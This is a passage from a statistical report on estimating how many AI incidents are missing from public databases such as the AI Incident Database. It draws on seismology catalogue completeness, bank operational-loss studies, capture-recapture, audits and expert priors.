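Bayesian software will still produce an answer. If she has no view on the tail index and considers every γ between 0 and 1 equally likely, she will still do so after a million entries, and her posterior for the true index will be spread evenly between 1 and 2. If she starts instead with a narrow prior around γ = 0.5, she will get a narrow posterior around an index of 1.5, which would look like a precise finding even though all the precision came from the prior.

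This problem isn't peculiar to power laws. Sun and Wang (2006), in *Sieve estimates for biased survival data*, give a short general argument. Take any severity distribution and detection curve that fit the data. Multiply the curve by some positive function of severity, divide the distribution by the same function and rescale it. The product of the two has the same shape as before, so the new pair fits the entries equally well. (The new curve must stay between 0 and 1, but multiplying it by a small enough constant ensures that.)

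One of their examples comes from a study of scleroderma, a rare disease, in Michigan. Patients diagnosed in 1980–85 seemed to live longer than those diagnosed in 1986–91, although medical care should have improved. Hospital records often didn't go back to 1980, so the researchers were more likely to find early patients who were still alive and had recent records. One of the researchers concluded that the biased sample entirely explained the result. He could conclude this because he knew how the records had reached him. The survival times alone would have fitted a real decline just as well.

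Incomplete reports can also make failures look less severe than they are. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes two populations of scores between 0 and 1. In the first, scores are spread evenly and every score enters the sample. In the second, high scores are more common but less likely to enter the sample, and these two effects cancel exactly, so the sample is also spread evenly. At the example's strongest setting, 10% of the first population scores above 0.9, compared with 18% of the second. The second population corresponds to AI incidents when companies conceal their worst failures.

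### Why the number of severe failures is easier to estimate

The analyst can say much more about the number of severe failures than about their share of all failures. Suppose a database holds 100 entries for one year, with a recorded index of 1, and includes every failure above 1,000 times the minimum severity. In the first column below, the database also includes all smaller failures. In the second, the detection probability is proportional to severity until it reaches 100% at 1,000 times the minimum.

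| | Constant detection | Proportional detection |
|---|---|---|
| True tail index | 1 | 2 |
| Detected fraction | 100% | 0.2% |
| All failures | 100 | 50,000 |
| Share above 1,000 times the minimum | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Number above 1,000 times the minimum | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The expected number of extreme failures is one every 10 years in the first case and one every 20 years in the second. These rates differ only by a factor of two because the second case has 500 times as many failures in total, but the share that are extreme is 1,000 times smaller.

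They nearly cancel because both cases produce the same density of entries just below 1,000 times the minimum, where nearly every failure is an entry. The two cases therefore have nearly the same density of failures at that level. Above it, the number of failures falls faster if the index is 2, which accounts for the remaining factor of two.

A regulator could work with this much uncertainty, but the insurer's share is still unknown, and the developer could have either zero or 49,900 unrecorded failures.

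In this example the reports are no longer exactly identical, because detection stops rising at 1,000 times the minimum. An analyst could check whether entries above that level follow an index of 1 or 2, but a set of 100 entries will usually contain none that large.

### Looking for saturation

If the detection curve is flat above some severity, the entries above that level can be used to estimate the true tail index. The remaining problem is finding that level, which seismologists have a lot of experience with.

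A network of seismometers detects nearly all large earthquakes and misses many small ones. The *completeness magnitude* is the level above which the network's catalogue is practically complete. Above it, earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law: their number typically falls about tenfold with each extra unit of magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so this law is a Pareto distribution in another form.

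A common method is to estimate the slope from all earthquakes above a low cut-off and raise the cut-off step by step. The slope rises as long as small earthquakes are missing and levels off when the cut-off reaches the completeness magnitude. An analyst could do the same with AI losses. If the true index is 2 and the chance of detection is proportional to the loss up to $10 million, her estimates will start near 1 and settle at 2 once her cut-off passes $10 million.

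Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Magnitude Completeness in Earthquake Catalogs*, tested nine methods of estimating the completeness magnitude on simulated catalogues from which they had removed small earthquakes. Most methods underestimated it when many earthquakes were missing. When the true value was 3.5 or higher, only a refined version of the step-by-step search remained reliable, and it needed about 300 earthquakes above the completeness magnitude.

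Setting the level too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, which only wastes data. *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (2020) warns that a level set too low can lead to severe underestimates of the slope, which make large earthquakes look too common.

The requirement of 300 entries above saturation is hard to meet for AI incidents. MIT's tracker has at most 332 incidents above grade 1 for direct financial harm. Some of them may have cost only $10,000, and the press is unlikely to cover a $10,000 loss as reliably as a $10 million one.

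The completeness level is even harder to estimate when it varies from place to place. Wang and colleagues combined simulated regions whose completeness magnitudes ranged from 1 to 5, with an average of 3. Most methods returned a value between 1 and 2. The best one came close to 3 when it had enough data, but about half of the regions were still missing some earthquakes above 3. An AI database that mixes well-covered and poorly covered countries has the same problem, because its average saturation level would be too low for the failures that get the least coverage.

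Saturation does not always appear. *Evaluating the incompleteness magnitude using an unbiased estimate of the b value* (2023), another study of earthquake catalogues, found a clear completeness magnitude of 2.5 for New Zealand. In the Japanese catalogue, the signal had not levelled off even at the highest cut-off of 4.5, so the study could conclude only that the completeness magnitude was higher. The New Zealand result is also uncertain, since Wang and colleagues' best method gave 3.13. The two studies may have used different years or areas, but with a typical slope there are about four times as many earthquakes above 2.5 as above 3.13.

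A more basic difficulty is that the estimated index can level off even when detection has not saturated. If the true index is 2 and detection keeps rising in proportion to severity throughout the range of the data, the estimate is wrong but stays at 1 for every cut-off. Seismologists can largely rule this out because they know how seismometers work and where they are. An analyst of AI incidents needs some other reason to believe that reporters are no more likely to cover a $100 million failure than a $10 million one.

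### Assuming a family of distributions

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues had little data showing saturation. Only about 5% of their reports exceeded $90 million, which is close to the estimated midpoint of the curve. They could estimate the curve because they assumed that losses follow a Pareto distribution from $1 million upwards.

If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the number of losses above each level forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In the data, the line for reported losses curved, falling slowly at first and then faster. If the true line is straight, the bend must come from the reporting curve, and the bend's position and sharpness give that curve's midpoint and steepness.

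But the bend might come from the distribution of the losses themselves. If losses are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the line bends even if every loss above $1 million is equally likely to become public. A bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.95, cut off at $1 million, fits the reported losses very well.

| | Actual reports | Pareto losses, logistic reporting | Lognormal losses, equal reporting |
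|---|---|---|---|
| Half of reports exceed | $6 million | $4.5 million | $5.8 million |
| 25% of reports exceed | $17 million | $14 million | $17 million |
| 5% of reports exceed | $88–93 million | $85 million | $93 million |
| 1% of reports exceed | $302–388 million | $296 million | $329 million |
| 1% of all losses exceed | unknown | $20 million | $329 million |

The Pareto column uses the version of the curve that divides by β, and it ignores inflation. The two models' values in the last row differ by a factor of 16, although both models come close to the actual reports. The whole correction from $300 million to $20 million therefore depends on the choice of family.

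The economists based their choice on a theorem about extreme values, which implies that losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a Pareto-type distribution if the tail is heavy. The theorem does not give a value for this threshold. They repeated the analysis with thresholds from $2 million to $10 million, and *b* stayed between 0.64 and 0.80 with no clear trend. They also found that the fit was worse for the largest losses. The largest report in one database was about $3 billion, but the model predicted $1.8 billion. They suggested that a threshold of $1 million might be too low.

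*Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007) later provided better evidence from the internal loss records of six large banks for 2001, which do not depend on the press. The estimate of *b* was 0.68 for the six banks together, close to the earlier 0.65, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 for individual banks. If losses followed the lognormal distribution in the table, the same kind of calculation for losses above $1 million would give a *b* of about 2. The internal records therefore support the corrected estimate, and it seems likely that reporting bias was large.

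The banks' loss records do not show that the Pareto family is right. The estimate for the six banks together fell from 0.68 to 0.31 when the economists used only a quarter as many of the largest losses. A lognormal distribution fitted about as many business lines and types of loss as the heavy-tailed families did, and the economists could not rule out a light tail at any of the six banks. Complete records from six large banks were not enough to identify the right family, so a few hundred press reports about AI failures won't be enough either.

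Some combinations of formulas are easier to estimate than others. Sun and Wang give the example of a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts, with detection that rises as a power of the lifetime. The data can fix all the parameters in this case because the Weibull formula contains an exponential factor that the detection curve cannot reproduce. With a Pareto distribution and the same detection curve, the data can fix only the difference a − γ. An analyst whose software gives a precise answer should therefore check whether it would also do so with another plausible family.

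Opdyke and Cavallo show in *Estimating operational risk capital* that maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting these models, can go badly wrong even with the right family if the data depart only modestly from its assumptions. Excluding small losses makes this worse because it increases the correlation between the estimated parameters, so an error in one carries over into another. The paper recommends estimators that give less influence to unusual observations. These may stabilise the fit, but they cannot show which of two families is right when both match the reports equally well.

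### A feature that affects detection but not severity

Economists' standard remedy for selected samples is to find a variable that changes the chance of selection without changing the outcome. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that James Heckman's selection model, the best known, can work without such a variable if its formula is right. Researchers generally recommend including one anyway, because the estimates can be poor without it.

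Reporting language is one example of how this might work for AI incidents. In an earlier example, the logistic curve had its midpoint at $1 million for failures reported in English and at $10 million for those reported only in Albanian. Suppose both groups have the same number of failures and the same distribution of severity.

| Loss | Chance of entering, English | Chance of entering, Albanian | English entries per Albanian entry |
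|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| $100,000 | 9% | 1% | 9.2 |
| $1 million | 50% | 9% | 5.5 |
| $10 million | 91% | 50% | 1.8 |
| $100 million | 99% | 91% | 1.1 |

The last column is the ratio of the two curves. It does not depend on the severity distribution, because the same number of failures happened in both groups at each level of loss. If English-speaking countries had twice as many failures, every ratio would double but the pattern would be the same. The analyst can estimate both midpoints and the steepness from the pattern. She can then divide the entries by the curves to find the severity distribution, without assuming it belongs to any particular family.

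The method assumes that the curves are logistic. If detection instead rises as s^1 in English and s^0.5 in Albanian, the recorded indices differ by 0.5. They would also differ by 0.5 if the powers were 0.5 and 0, so the analyst learns how the two curves differ but not the true index. Anything that affects both languages equally also cancels out of the ratio. If victims everywhere are more likely to notice a large loss than a small one, she will mistake that effect for a feature of the severity distribution.

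Language is a doubtful choice in practice because it probably affects severity too. Many of the Albanian-language cases in the AI Incident Database concern manipulated media, and the systems in use and the sums at stake differ between Kosovo and the United States. Business lines also failed as a remedy in the bank study because both severity and reporting could vary with them. The inclusion funnel of Mengesha and colleagues suggests other candidates, such as whether a topic is fashionable, but developers may also be deploying more powerful systems in fashionable fields.

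The amount of competing news may be a more promising candidate. A major earthquake takes up reporters' time but does not change how much a billing error cost the week before. If small AI failures are missing from the database in such weeks and large ones are not, that would be evidence about how the chance of detection depends on severity. Nobody seems to have tried this for AI incidents, and with a few hundred entries a year the effect might be too small to measure.

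### Several databases with different curves

Using two databases could help in a similar way. Because both draw on the same failures, the analyst does not have to assume that two groups of failures are equally severe. Lloyd and Jones (2000), in *Nonparametric density estimation from biased data with unknown biasing function*, showed how to estimate a distribution and its selection curve together without assuming a formula for either. Their method requires two independent samples from one fixed population, and it also estimates the population's size.

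An analyst needs to know which failures appear in both databases. If the databases are independent samples, the share of one database's $1 million failures that also appear in the other estimates the second database's probability of detecting a $1 million failure. Without matching the entries, the analyst has only the ratio of the two curves, with the same limits as in the language example. Sun and Wang add that the overlap is informative only within the range of severities it covers. If no $20,000 failure appears in both databases, the method gives no estimate at $20,000.

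The bank study had two databases, but they were too similar to be of much use in checking the correction. The vendors drew on similar news sources, the median and the 75th percentile of US losses were the same in both databases, and the estimated midpoints were both $86 million. This agreement, which De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found reassuring, shows that the estimates did not depend on one vendor's methods. But if newspapers don't report small losses, both vendors miss the same ones, and their estimates will agree whether or not the correction is right.

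The public AI databases have the same weakness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children from the three main databases, notes that all three rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. They would all tend to miss slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, so comparing them would not reveal the gap.

Sources that do not depend on journalists would have more distinct curves. In their study of AI insurance, Trout and colleagues also used disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and counts of notices under the EU's Digital Services Act. These sources are hard to combine with press reports. The company figures include harms the companies prevented, for example by banning an account, and several users may send notices about the same incident. An analyst would first have to limit each source to the same kind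 of failure, which is usually impossible with aggregate counts.

### A flat curve and a known level

An analyst can estimate the shape of the tail as long as the detection curve is flat, but to count failures she also needs to know the curve's height, such as the ceiling of 0.6 in the earlier example.

This distinction affects the best-known number in the bank study. The claim that an $86 million loss has a 50% chance of becoming public assumes that the chance approaches 100% for the largest losses. The reports show only where the curve reaches half its ceiling. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues list reasons why a loss may never appear in a database, including confidential legal settlements. Large losses can end in such settlements too. If the ceiling were 50%, the model would fit the reports equally well, but an $86 million loss would have only a 25% chance of becoming public.

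Changing the ceiling would also change the estimated number of losses. Under the version of the curve that divides by β, about one in 70 losses above $1 million becomes public if the ceiling is 100%, and about one in 140 if it is 50%.

The economists took the shape of the loss distribution from public databases, but they got the number of losses by asking banks. They learned that a typical large international bank has 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year. An analyst who wants to count AI incidents would need a similar figure from companies, or an audit of their internal logs.

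## Finding outside evidence on the chance of detection

An analyst can't tell from incident reports how many failures they leave out, so she needs outside evidence. Gravitational-wave astronomers get this evidence by adding simulated signals to their data and counting how many their search finds. An AI researcher can't do this, because she would have to cause a real failure and wait to see whether a journalist noticed. If she sent invented failures to a database, she would test only its editors, and any they accepted would be false entries.

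A researcher could measure how often incident database editors accept submissions by sending them a few hundred published reports of real AI failures. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted one incident each to the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC to see how submission works. A larger test would still miss failures that nobody wrote about, which are probably most of the failures missing from the databases. For those, the researcher needs records that someone kept for another purpose.

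### Auditing a database against known failures

For an audit, the analyst collects failures from a source such as court files, a regulator's decisions or a company's log. She grades their severity before opening the database, so that press coverage can't influence her, and then searches the database for each failure.

Suppose she has 40 known failures and finds 10 of them. If *p* is the detection probability, the likelihood is proportional to p¹⁰(1 − p)³⁰. With a flat prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior has a mean of 0.26 and a 95% range from about 0.14 to 0.40. This overall estimate can hide a large difference between grades, as in this invented breakdown.

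| Severity | Known failures | Found in the database | 95% range for the detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | 8 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| Mild | 30 | 2 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| All | 40 | 10 | 0.14 to 0.40 |

The insurer needs the ratio between the first two rows. The best guess is that a severe failure is 12 times as likely to enter the database as a mild one, but the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 40.

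Small audits give poor estimates of very small probabilities. In the first invented table of this report, a mild failure had a 0.1% chance of entering the database. An audit of 40 such failures would almost certainly find none of them in the database. With a flat prior, the posterior mean would be 1/42, or 2.4%, 24 times too high. The nine mild entries in that table would then imply about 380 mild failures instead of 9,000.

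The flat prior causes much of this error, because it makes a probability between 50% and 51% as likely as one below 1%. A prior spread evenly over the logarithm of *p*, from 0.01% to 100%, is more sensible here. With that prior, the 40 misses would show only that *p* is probably below about 2%. She would need thousands of known mild failures to estimate a probability of 0.1% accurately.

The audit mainly requires time to read case files, which should be modest for 40 cases. The larger problem is that failures reach a court or a regulator for some of the same reasons they reach the press. Suppose half of all failures are conspicuous, with a 40% chance of entering the database and a 10% chance of leading to a lawsuit. The other half are obscure, with chances of 2% and 1%. The average chance of detection is then 21%. But among 1,000 failures, 50 conspicuous and five obscure ones lead to lawsuits,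 and the database holds about 20 of these 55, or 37%. The audit makes the database look more complete than it is, so the analyst underestimates the number of failures.

A lawsuit can also cause the coverage that puts a failure in the database. Mengesha and colleagues note that people submit both legal filings and news articles to the AI Incident Database. One remedy is to count a failure as found only if the database cites a report from before the lawsuit. The OECD says in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor. Once it does, those sources will no longer be an independent check on the monitor.

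Searching the web for known failures is an even worse way to build a comparison list. According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, a research assistant assembled much of the initial collection from the first three pages of Google results. An analyst who builds her list the same way will find many of the same incidents and overestimate the database's chance of detecting a failure.

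Company logs could include failures that led to neither a lawsuit nor an article. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls partnerships with the organisations that deploy AI the most direct way to get such data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers log what their agents do and give investigators the logs on request. With a company's permission, an auditor could search such logs for failures that no user complained about.

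Even a company's log is incomplete. Trout and colleagues point out that companies investing more in detection find more violations. A careless company may therefore have a short log, and a careful one may be more willing to share its log.

Securities filings are easier to obtain because they are public. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for database incidents in filings, but an audit would start with failures reported in filings and count how many are also in the databases. The researchers' published corpus would be a good place to start, because it labels passages in which a company acknowledges that an AI harm has already occurred. The result would apply only to listed companies and mostly to failures that matter to investors.

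### Overlap between databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many of a second catch have marks. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works on two lists of failures.

Suppose one database has 200 entries, another has 150, and 60 failures appear in both. The first database holds 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also holds 40% of all failures, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. In general, the estimate is the product of the sizes of the two databases divided by the number of shared entries.

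The answer changes greatly if the analyst separates the entries by severity.

| Severity | First database | Second database | Shared | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 70 | 56 | 100 |
| Mild | 120 | 80 | 4 | 2,400 |
| Sum of the two grades | 200 | 150 | 60 | 2,500 |
| Without separating grades | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |

The figure of 500 is too low because severe failures are likely to be in both databases. They account for 56 of the 60 matches and make both databases look nearly complete. Separating the grades also gives a rough detection curve for the first database, with rates of 80% (56/70) for severe failures and 5% (4/80) for mild ones.

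The estimate for mild failures depends on only four matches. With two it would be 4,800, and with six it would be 1,600. Mild failures also vary in language, country and type of harm, which can bias the total downwards, as mixing the grades did.

*Shared news sources* are an even more serious problem. Suppose 2,400 mild failures happened, but only 240 reached the press, and both databases rely entirely on the press. The first picks up half of those stories and the second picks up a third, independently of each other. They would hold 120 and 80 mild failures, as in the table, but share 40 instead of four. The formula would give 120 × 80 / 40 = 240, which is the correct number of mild failures that reached the press but omits the other 2,160.

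The real databases share sources. Agarwal and Nene found that the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times* had supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database by May 2024. AIAAIC itself had submitted 25 of the database's 657 incidents. An analyst should exclude such copies, because a few can change the estimate a lot. If the first database in the table had copied four additional mild failures from the second, the estimate would fall from 2,400 to 1,240.

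The estimated total can also be too high. If one database covers mainly the English-language press and the other mainly the Albanian press, they will share few entries, which raises the estimate. The main AI databases rely on similar news sources, however, so their estimated total is probably too low.

Few published figures show how much incident databases overlap. In *SoK*, May, Krüger and Leich combined four databases as they stood in January 2024: AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and two smaller ones. They first selected 648 entries on incidents from 2014 to 2023 that posed risks to safety or security, and 442 remained after they removed duplicates. They also note that the other three databases largely repeat entries from AIAAIC.

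They don't give the overlap for each pair of databases, but a rough calculation shows how misleading an estimate based on overlap could be. Suppose all 206 duplicates were AIAAIC incidents that also appeared in the other three databases combined. The formula then gives a total of at most 510, reached when each list has 324 entries (324 × 324 / 206 ≈ 510). This would mean that the four databases together hold at least 87% of all such AI failures in the decade. It is much more plausible that they hold most of the failures that certain newspapers covered.

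Other studies don't report how many incidents each pair of databases shares, which is needed to estimate the chance of detection. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor without removing duplicates across them. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three, with 2,872 incidents from the first two databases combined and 6,129 from the OECD alone, but they don't report the overlap for each pair. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists incidents involving children after removing duplicates, with 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

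Counting the matches would take fairly little work, because Allmendinger and colleagues have released the prompts they used to match records. Their program grouped records with similar descriptions and dates within 45 days of each other, then used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. For doubtful pairs of groups or of hand-edited records, it ran this check three times and used the majority result.

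However, the prompts would need some changes. They tell the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. For capture–recapture, missing a match is just as harmful, because missing two of the four mild matches in the table would double the estimate. Dates are also unreliable for matching. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was typically 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days later.

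Access to the data is also limited. Mengesha and colleagues could download only 100 results at a time from the OECD's monitor, and Agarwal and Nene report that AIAAIC gives its data on harms only to premium members. The analyst would probably have to grade severity herself.

With a third database, she could estimate how strongly some pairs depend on each other, but not how many failures the press never covered.

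### Reports required by law

A legal duty to report failures above a stated threshold could provide a much better reference list, because inclusion wouldn't depend on a journalist's interest. If nearly every company complied, the list would be close to complete above the threshold. The table lists the main duties as Mengesha and colleagues described them in May 2026.

| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | Do the reports become public? |
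|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | No requirement; they go to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No requirement; they go to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No requirement |
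| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No requirement |
| US crash reporting order | Companies with automated driving systems | Crashes with stated outcomes, such as a tow-away | Yes |

As of December 2026, New York's law has not taken effect, so it provides no evidence about failures in 2025 or 2026. The EU's duties apply in stages, so an analyst has to check that each one covered the systems and dates she is studying. Mengesha and colleagues object that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. SB 53 covers such extreme events that even a complete list of them would provide no evidence about smaller failures, such as a refund bot's error that costs a customer $500.

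The authorities could help without publishing any reports. For example, an official could search the public databases for the incidents in 40 confidential reports and announce only that 10 were there, with a breakdown by severity. This would give outside researchers an audit of the databases without identifying any company. It would take a few days of an official's time, and no authority appears to have done it.

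The crash data are the only list in the table that outsiders can readily use. They include 1,021 incidents for 2025, while Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database in October 2025. Even if all 75 had been on the 2025 crash list, the database would have held only about 7% of that list. The true share must be much lower, because the 75 go back at least to 2016 and include crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. Editors may have added some 2025 crashes to the database after October, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

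That 7% is an average over crashes of all severities above the threshold. A proper audit would match the two lists crash by crash and count the matches separately for deaths, hospital visits and tow-aways. This would show how much the chance of detection rises with severity for at least one kind of AI failure.

The result would be hard to apply to other AI systems. Most of their failures are harder to notice and attribute than a robotaxi crash. But novel chatbot failures still make the news, and minor robotaxi crashes may no longer do so.

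The list may also be incomplete, because companies may not report every crash they should. If they report only 80%, the 1,021 reports represent about 1,280 crashes. The missing crashes are probably also less likely to reach the press, since a company that hides a crash from its regulator won't tell a reporter about it. An audit that uses only reported crashes would then overestimate the chance of detection.

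### Surveys and company statistics

Road-safety researchers also estimate how many crashes are missing from official records. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates, partly from a telephone survey of households, that about 60% of crashes that damage only property and about a third of crashes that injure someone are never reported to police. An analyst can therefore correct police counts by multiplying the number of property-only crashes by 2.5 and the number of injury crashes by 1.5.

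These corrections matter when comparing robotaxis with human drivers. Robotaxi companies have to report many crashes that human drivers might settle privately, so uncorrected police counts make human drivers look safer than they are. Researchers at Waymo, a robotaxi company, have therefore scaled up human crash counts.

A similar survey could ask a random sample of people whether an AI system had cost them money in the past year, how much they lost, and whom they told. It would be most useful for common, mild harms, which audits measure poorly. A survey of 10,000 people would find about 100 cases of a harm that affects 1% of people a year, but probably none of a harm that affects one person in 100,000.

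Surveys are expensive, and people forget small losses. They also can't report a failure they don't know about. For example, someone overcharged because of a faulty credit model may never learn that a model was involved.

Company statistics can fill part of the gap. Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and data from AI providers for harms that are very common or too private to report. They estimate that chatbots mishandled suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations, which is about 700,000 for each AI Incident Database entry about an individual. The comparison is loose because one person can have many such conversations, and most of them probably led to no injury. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

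### Asking experts

When no list or survey exists, an analyst can ask people who know the field. Guillen, Gustafsson and colleagues (2007) did this for bank and insurance losses in *Using External Data in Operational Risk*, interviewing eight senior risk managers at an international insurer. Each manager estimated the chance that a loss would become public, for seven types of loss and several sizes. Guillen and colleagues then drew a smooth curve through the estimates for each type.

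The experts thought large losses were more likely to become public than small ones, but never put the chance above 99%. They considered errors in executing transactions the least likely to be reported.

Guillen and colleagues combined these curves with a commercial database of more than 10,000 public losses. They fitted three families of distributions, and the range in the last column shows how much the choice of family mattered.

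| Type of loss | Public losses | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 1,247 | 1,708–1,798 |
| Clients, products and system failures | 6,526 | 9,720–11,668 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 75 | 363–419 |

Across all seven types, the estimates imply that about 60% of losses became public. In the Boston Fed economists' model, the share was about one in 70 for losses above $1 million. The two studies used different databases, which may have had different minimum loss sizes, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly 40-fold gap. Either the experts greatly overestimated how much becomes public, or the economists' Pareto assumption added many small losses that never happened. An analyst who used only one of the studies would miss this discrepancy.

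Guillen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weak. They write that very little is known about the extent of under-reporting, and even less about whether experts can estimate it.

Their results for capital are also puzzling. When they used the lognormal family of distributions, the correction raised the number of losses by 62% but raised the total annual loss that a firm should exceed only once in 1,000 years by 84%. The average loss seems to have risen, although a correction that adds mostly small losses should lower it. The way they fitted the curves may explain this.

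Expert judgement is quick to collect, since eight interviews might take a week. Its main bias is that experts know only about the failures they have heard of, which are the ones most likely to become public. An analyst can test for this by including questions that she can answer from data, such as what share of reportable robotaxi crashes in 2025 are in the AI Incident Database. The answer is below about 7%, so if an expert says half, she should give less weight to that expert's estimates for chatbot failures.

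Mengesha and colleagues use expert judgement only when no public data support even a rough estimate. They recommend giving no estimate if the experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For many kinds of AI failure, it may be right to give no estimate.

### Putting the evidence into the model

Evidence about detection can enter the model either as a *prior* on the detection curve or as an extra factor in the likelihood. An audit provides a factor. Let d(s) be the detection probability for a failure of severity *s*. Each known failure that is in the database contributes d(s), and each one that is missing contributes 1 − d(s):

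L(audit) = product over found failures of d(sᵢ) × product over missing failures of [1 − d(sⱼ)]

If the analyst multiplies the main likelihood by this factor, the audit data help determine the curve's midpoint, steepness and ceiling. If the analyst uses one probability p per grade instead of a curve, the factor for a grade with 10 incidents found and 30 missing is p¹⁰(1 − p)³⁰.

The failures on the reference list that she finds in the database should be left out of the main likelihood to avoid counting them twice. If the list contains a large share of all failures, removing these matches leaves noticeably fewer entries, and the main likelihood has to allow for that.

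Capture–recapture uses the same formula, with the second database as the reference list. In the earlier table, the first database contains 56 of the 70 severe failures in the second and 4 of the 80 mild ones.

To allow for selection in the reference list, she can replace d(s) with θ × d(s), which can't exceed 1. Here θ is how many times as likely a failure on that list is to be in the database as a typical failure of the same severity. The first two rows below come from the earlier examples. The third assumes that the database contains 10% of reported crashes and none of the unreported ones.

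| Reference list | Share found in the database | True detection probability | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court files | 37% | 21% | 1.7 |
| Another database that relies on the press, mild failures | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Mandatory reports with 80% compliance | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |

The audit can't determine θ, because doubling θ and halving the detection probability gives the same result. She has to choose a prior for θ and defend it. If she thinks θ is between 1 and 3 for court files, finding 10 of 40 is compatible with a detection probability from about 0.05 to 0.40, instead of 0.14 to 0.40.

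A survey provides a prior on the number of failures rather than on the chance of detection. Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty in such an estimate as a factor *u*, with a 95% range from the estimate divided by *u* to the estimate multiplied by *u*. If the estimate is 10,000 mild failures and *u* is 2, the range is 5,000 to 20,000. Nine database entries then imply a detection probability between about 0.05% and 0.2%, before allowing for random variation in such a small count.

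Expert estimates provide a prior on the detection curve. If an expert thinks a mild failure has a 1% chance of entering the database, and would be surprised by less than 0.1% or more than 10%, the analyst can use a bell curve for the logarithm of that probability. *Combining underreported internal and external data for operational risk measurement* (Guillen, Gustafsson and Nielsen) proposes a model that also includes a fixed threshold below which a firm records nothing. For an AI company's log, an analyst could likewise use a fixed threshold for small failures and the experts' curve for the rest.

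If eight experts gave this same range and she multiplied their priors as if they were independent, the factor of 10 on either side of the estimate would shrink to about 2.3. But Guillen and colleagues' eight managers worked for the same insurer and could all see the same database of public losses, so their errors were probably similar. Averaging the eight priors instead would keep the full range.

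Evidence about one kind of failure should influence estimates for another kind less than estimates for its own. A hierarchical model can link the detection curves of robotaxis and chatbots, just as it can link the severity distributions of different harms. But with audits of only one or two kinds of failure, the data can't show how similar the curves are, so the analyst has to assume how similar they are. If she assumes they are nearly identical, a precise audit of robotaxi crashes will produce a precise estimate for chatbots, even though nobody has checked it against chatbot failures.

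## Fitting the model and testing it

Once an analyst has some evidence on the detection curve, she can fit the whole model with standard statistical software. Much of the work is in the choices she makes beforehand and the tests she runs afterwards. In outline, with *n* entries and an unknown number of failures N, the procedure is:

```
choose the population, the minimum severity and a severity family
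set priors on the family's parameters, the detection curve and N
simulate M failures once and keep them

for each candidate set of parameters:
    α     = weighted share of the M failures that enter the database
    fit   = sum over the n entries of log(chance of that record)
    count = n × log(N) − N × α
    audit = log-likelihood of the audit results
    score = log(prior) + fit + count + audit
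    keep or reject the candidate according to its score

the candidates kept are the posterior
```

A program called a *sampler* runs the loop. It moves at random through the possible parameter values, mostly visiting those with high scores. Mandel and colleagues used the sampler Stan for their star survey. If 95% of the candidates the sampler keeps have a severe share between 0.3% and 2%, that is the 95% range. The analyst should start the sampler from several points. If the runs settle on different answers, she can't trust any of them.

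### Choosing a severity family

For losses in money, the main choices are a lognormal distribution, a Pareto distribution, or a *spliced* distribution with a lognormal body and a Pareto tail. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) explain in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* that insurers splice because a tail model may fit only above a high threshold, but insurers also have to price smaller losses. If severity comes in grades, an analyst can estimate each grade's share directly and doesn't need a distribution family.

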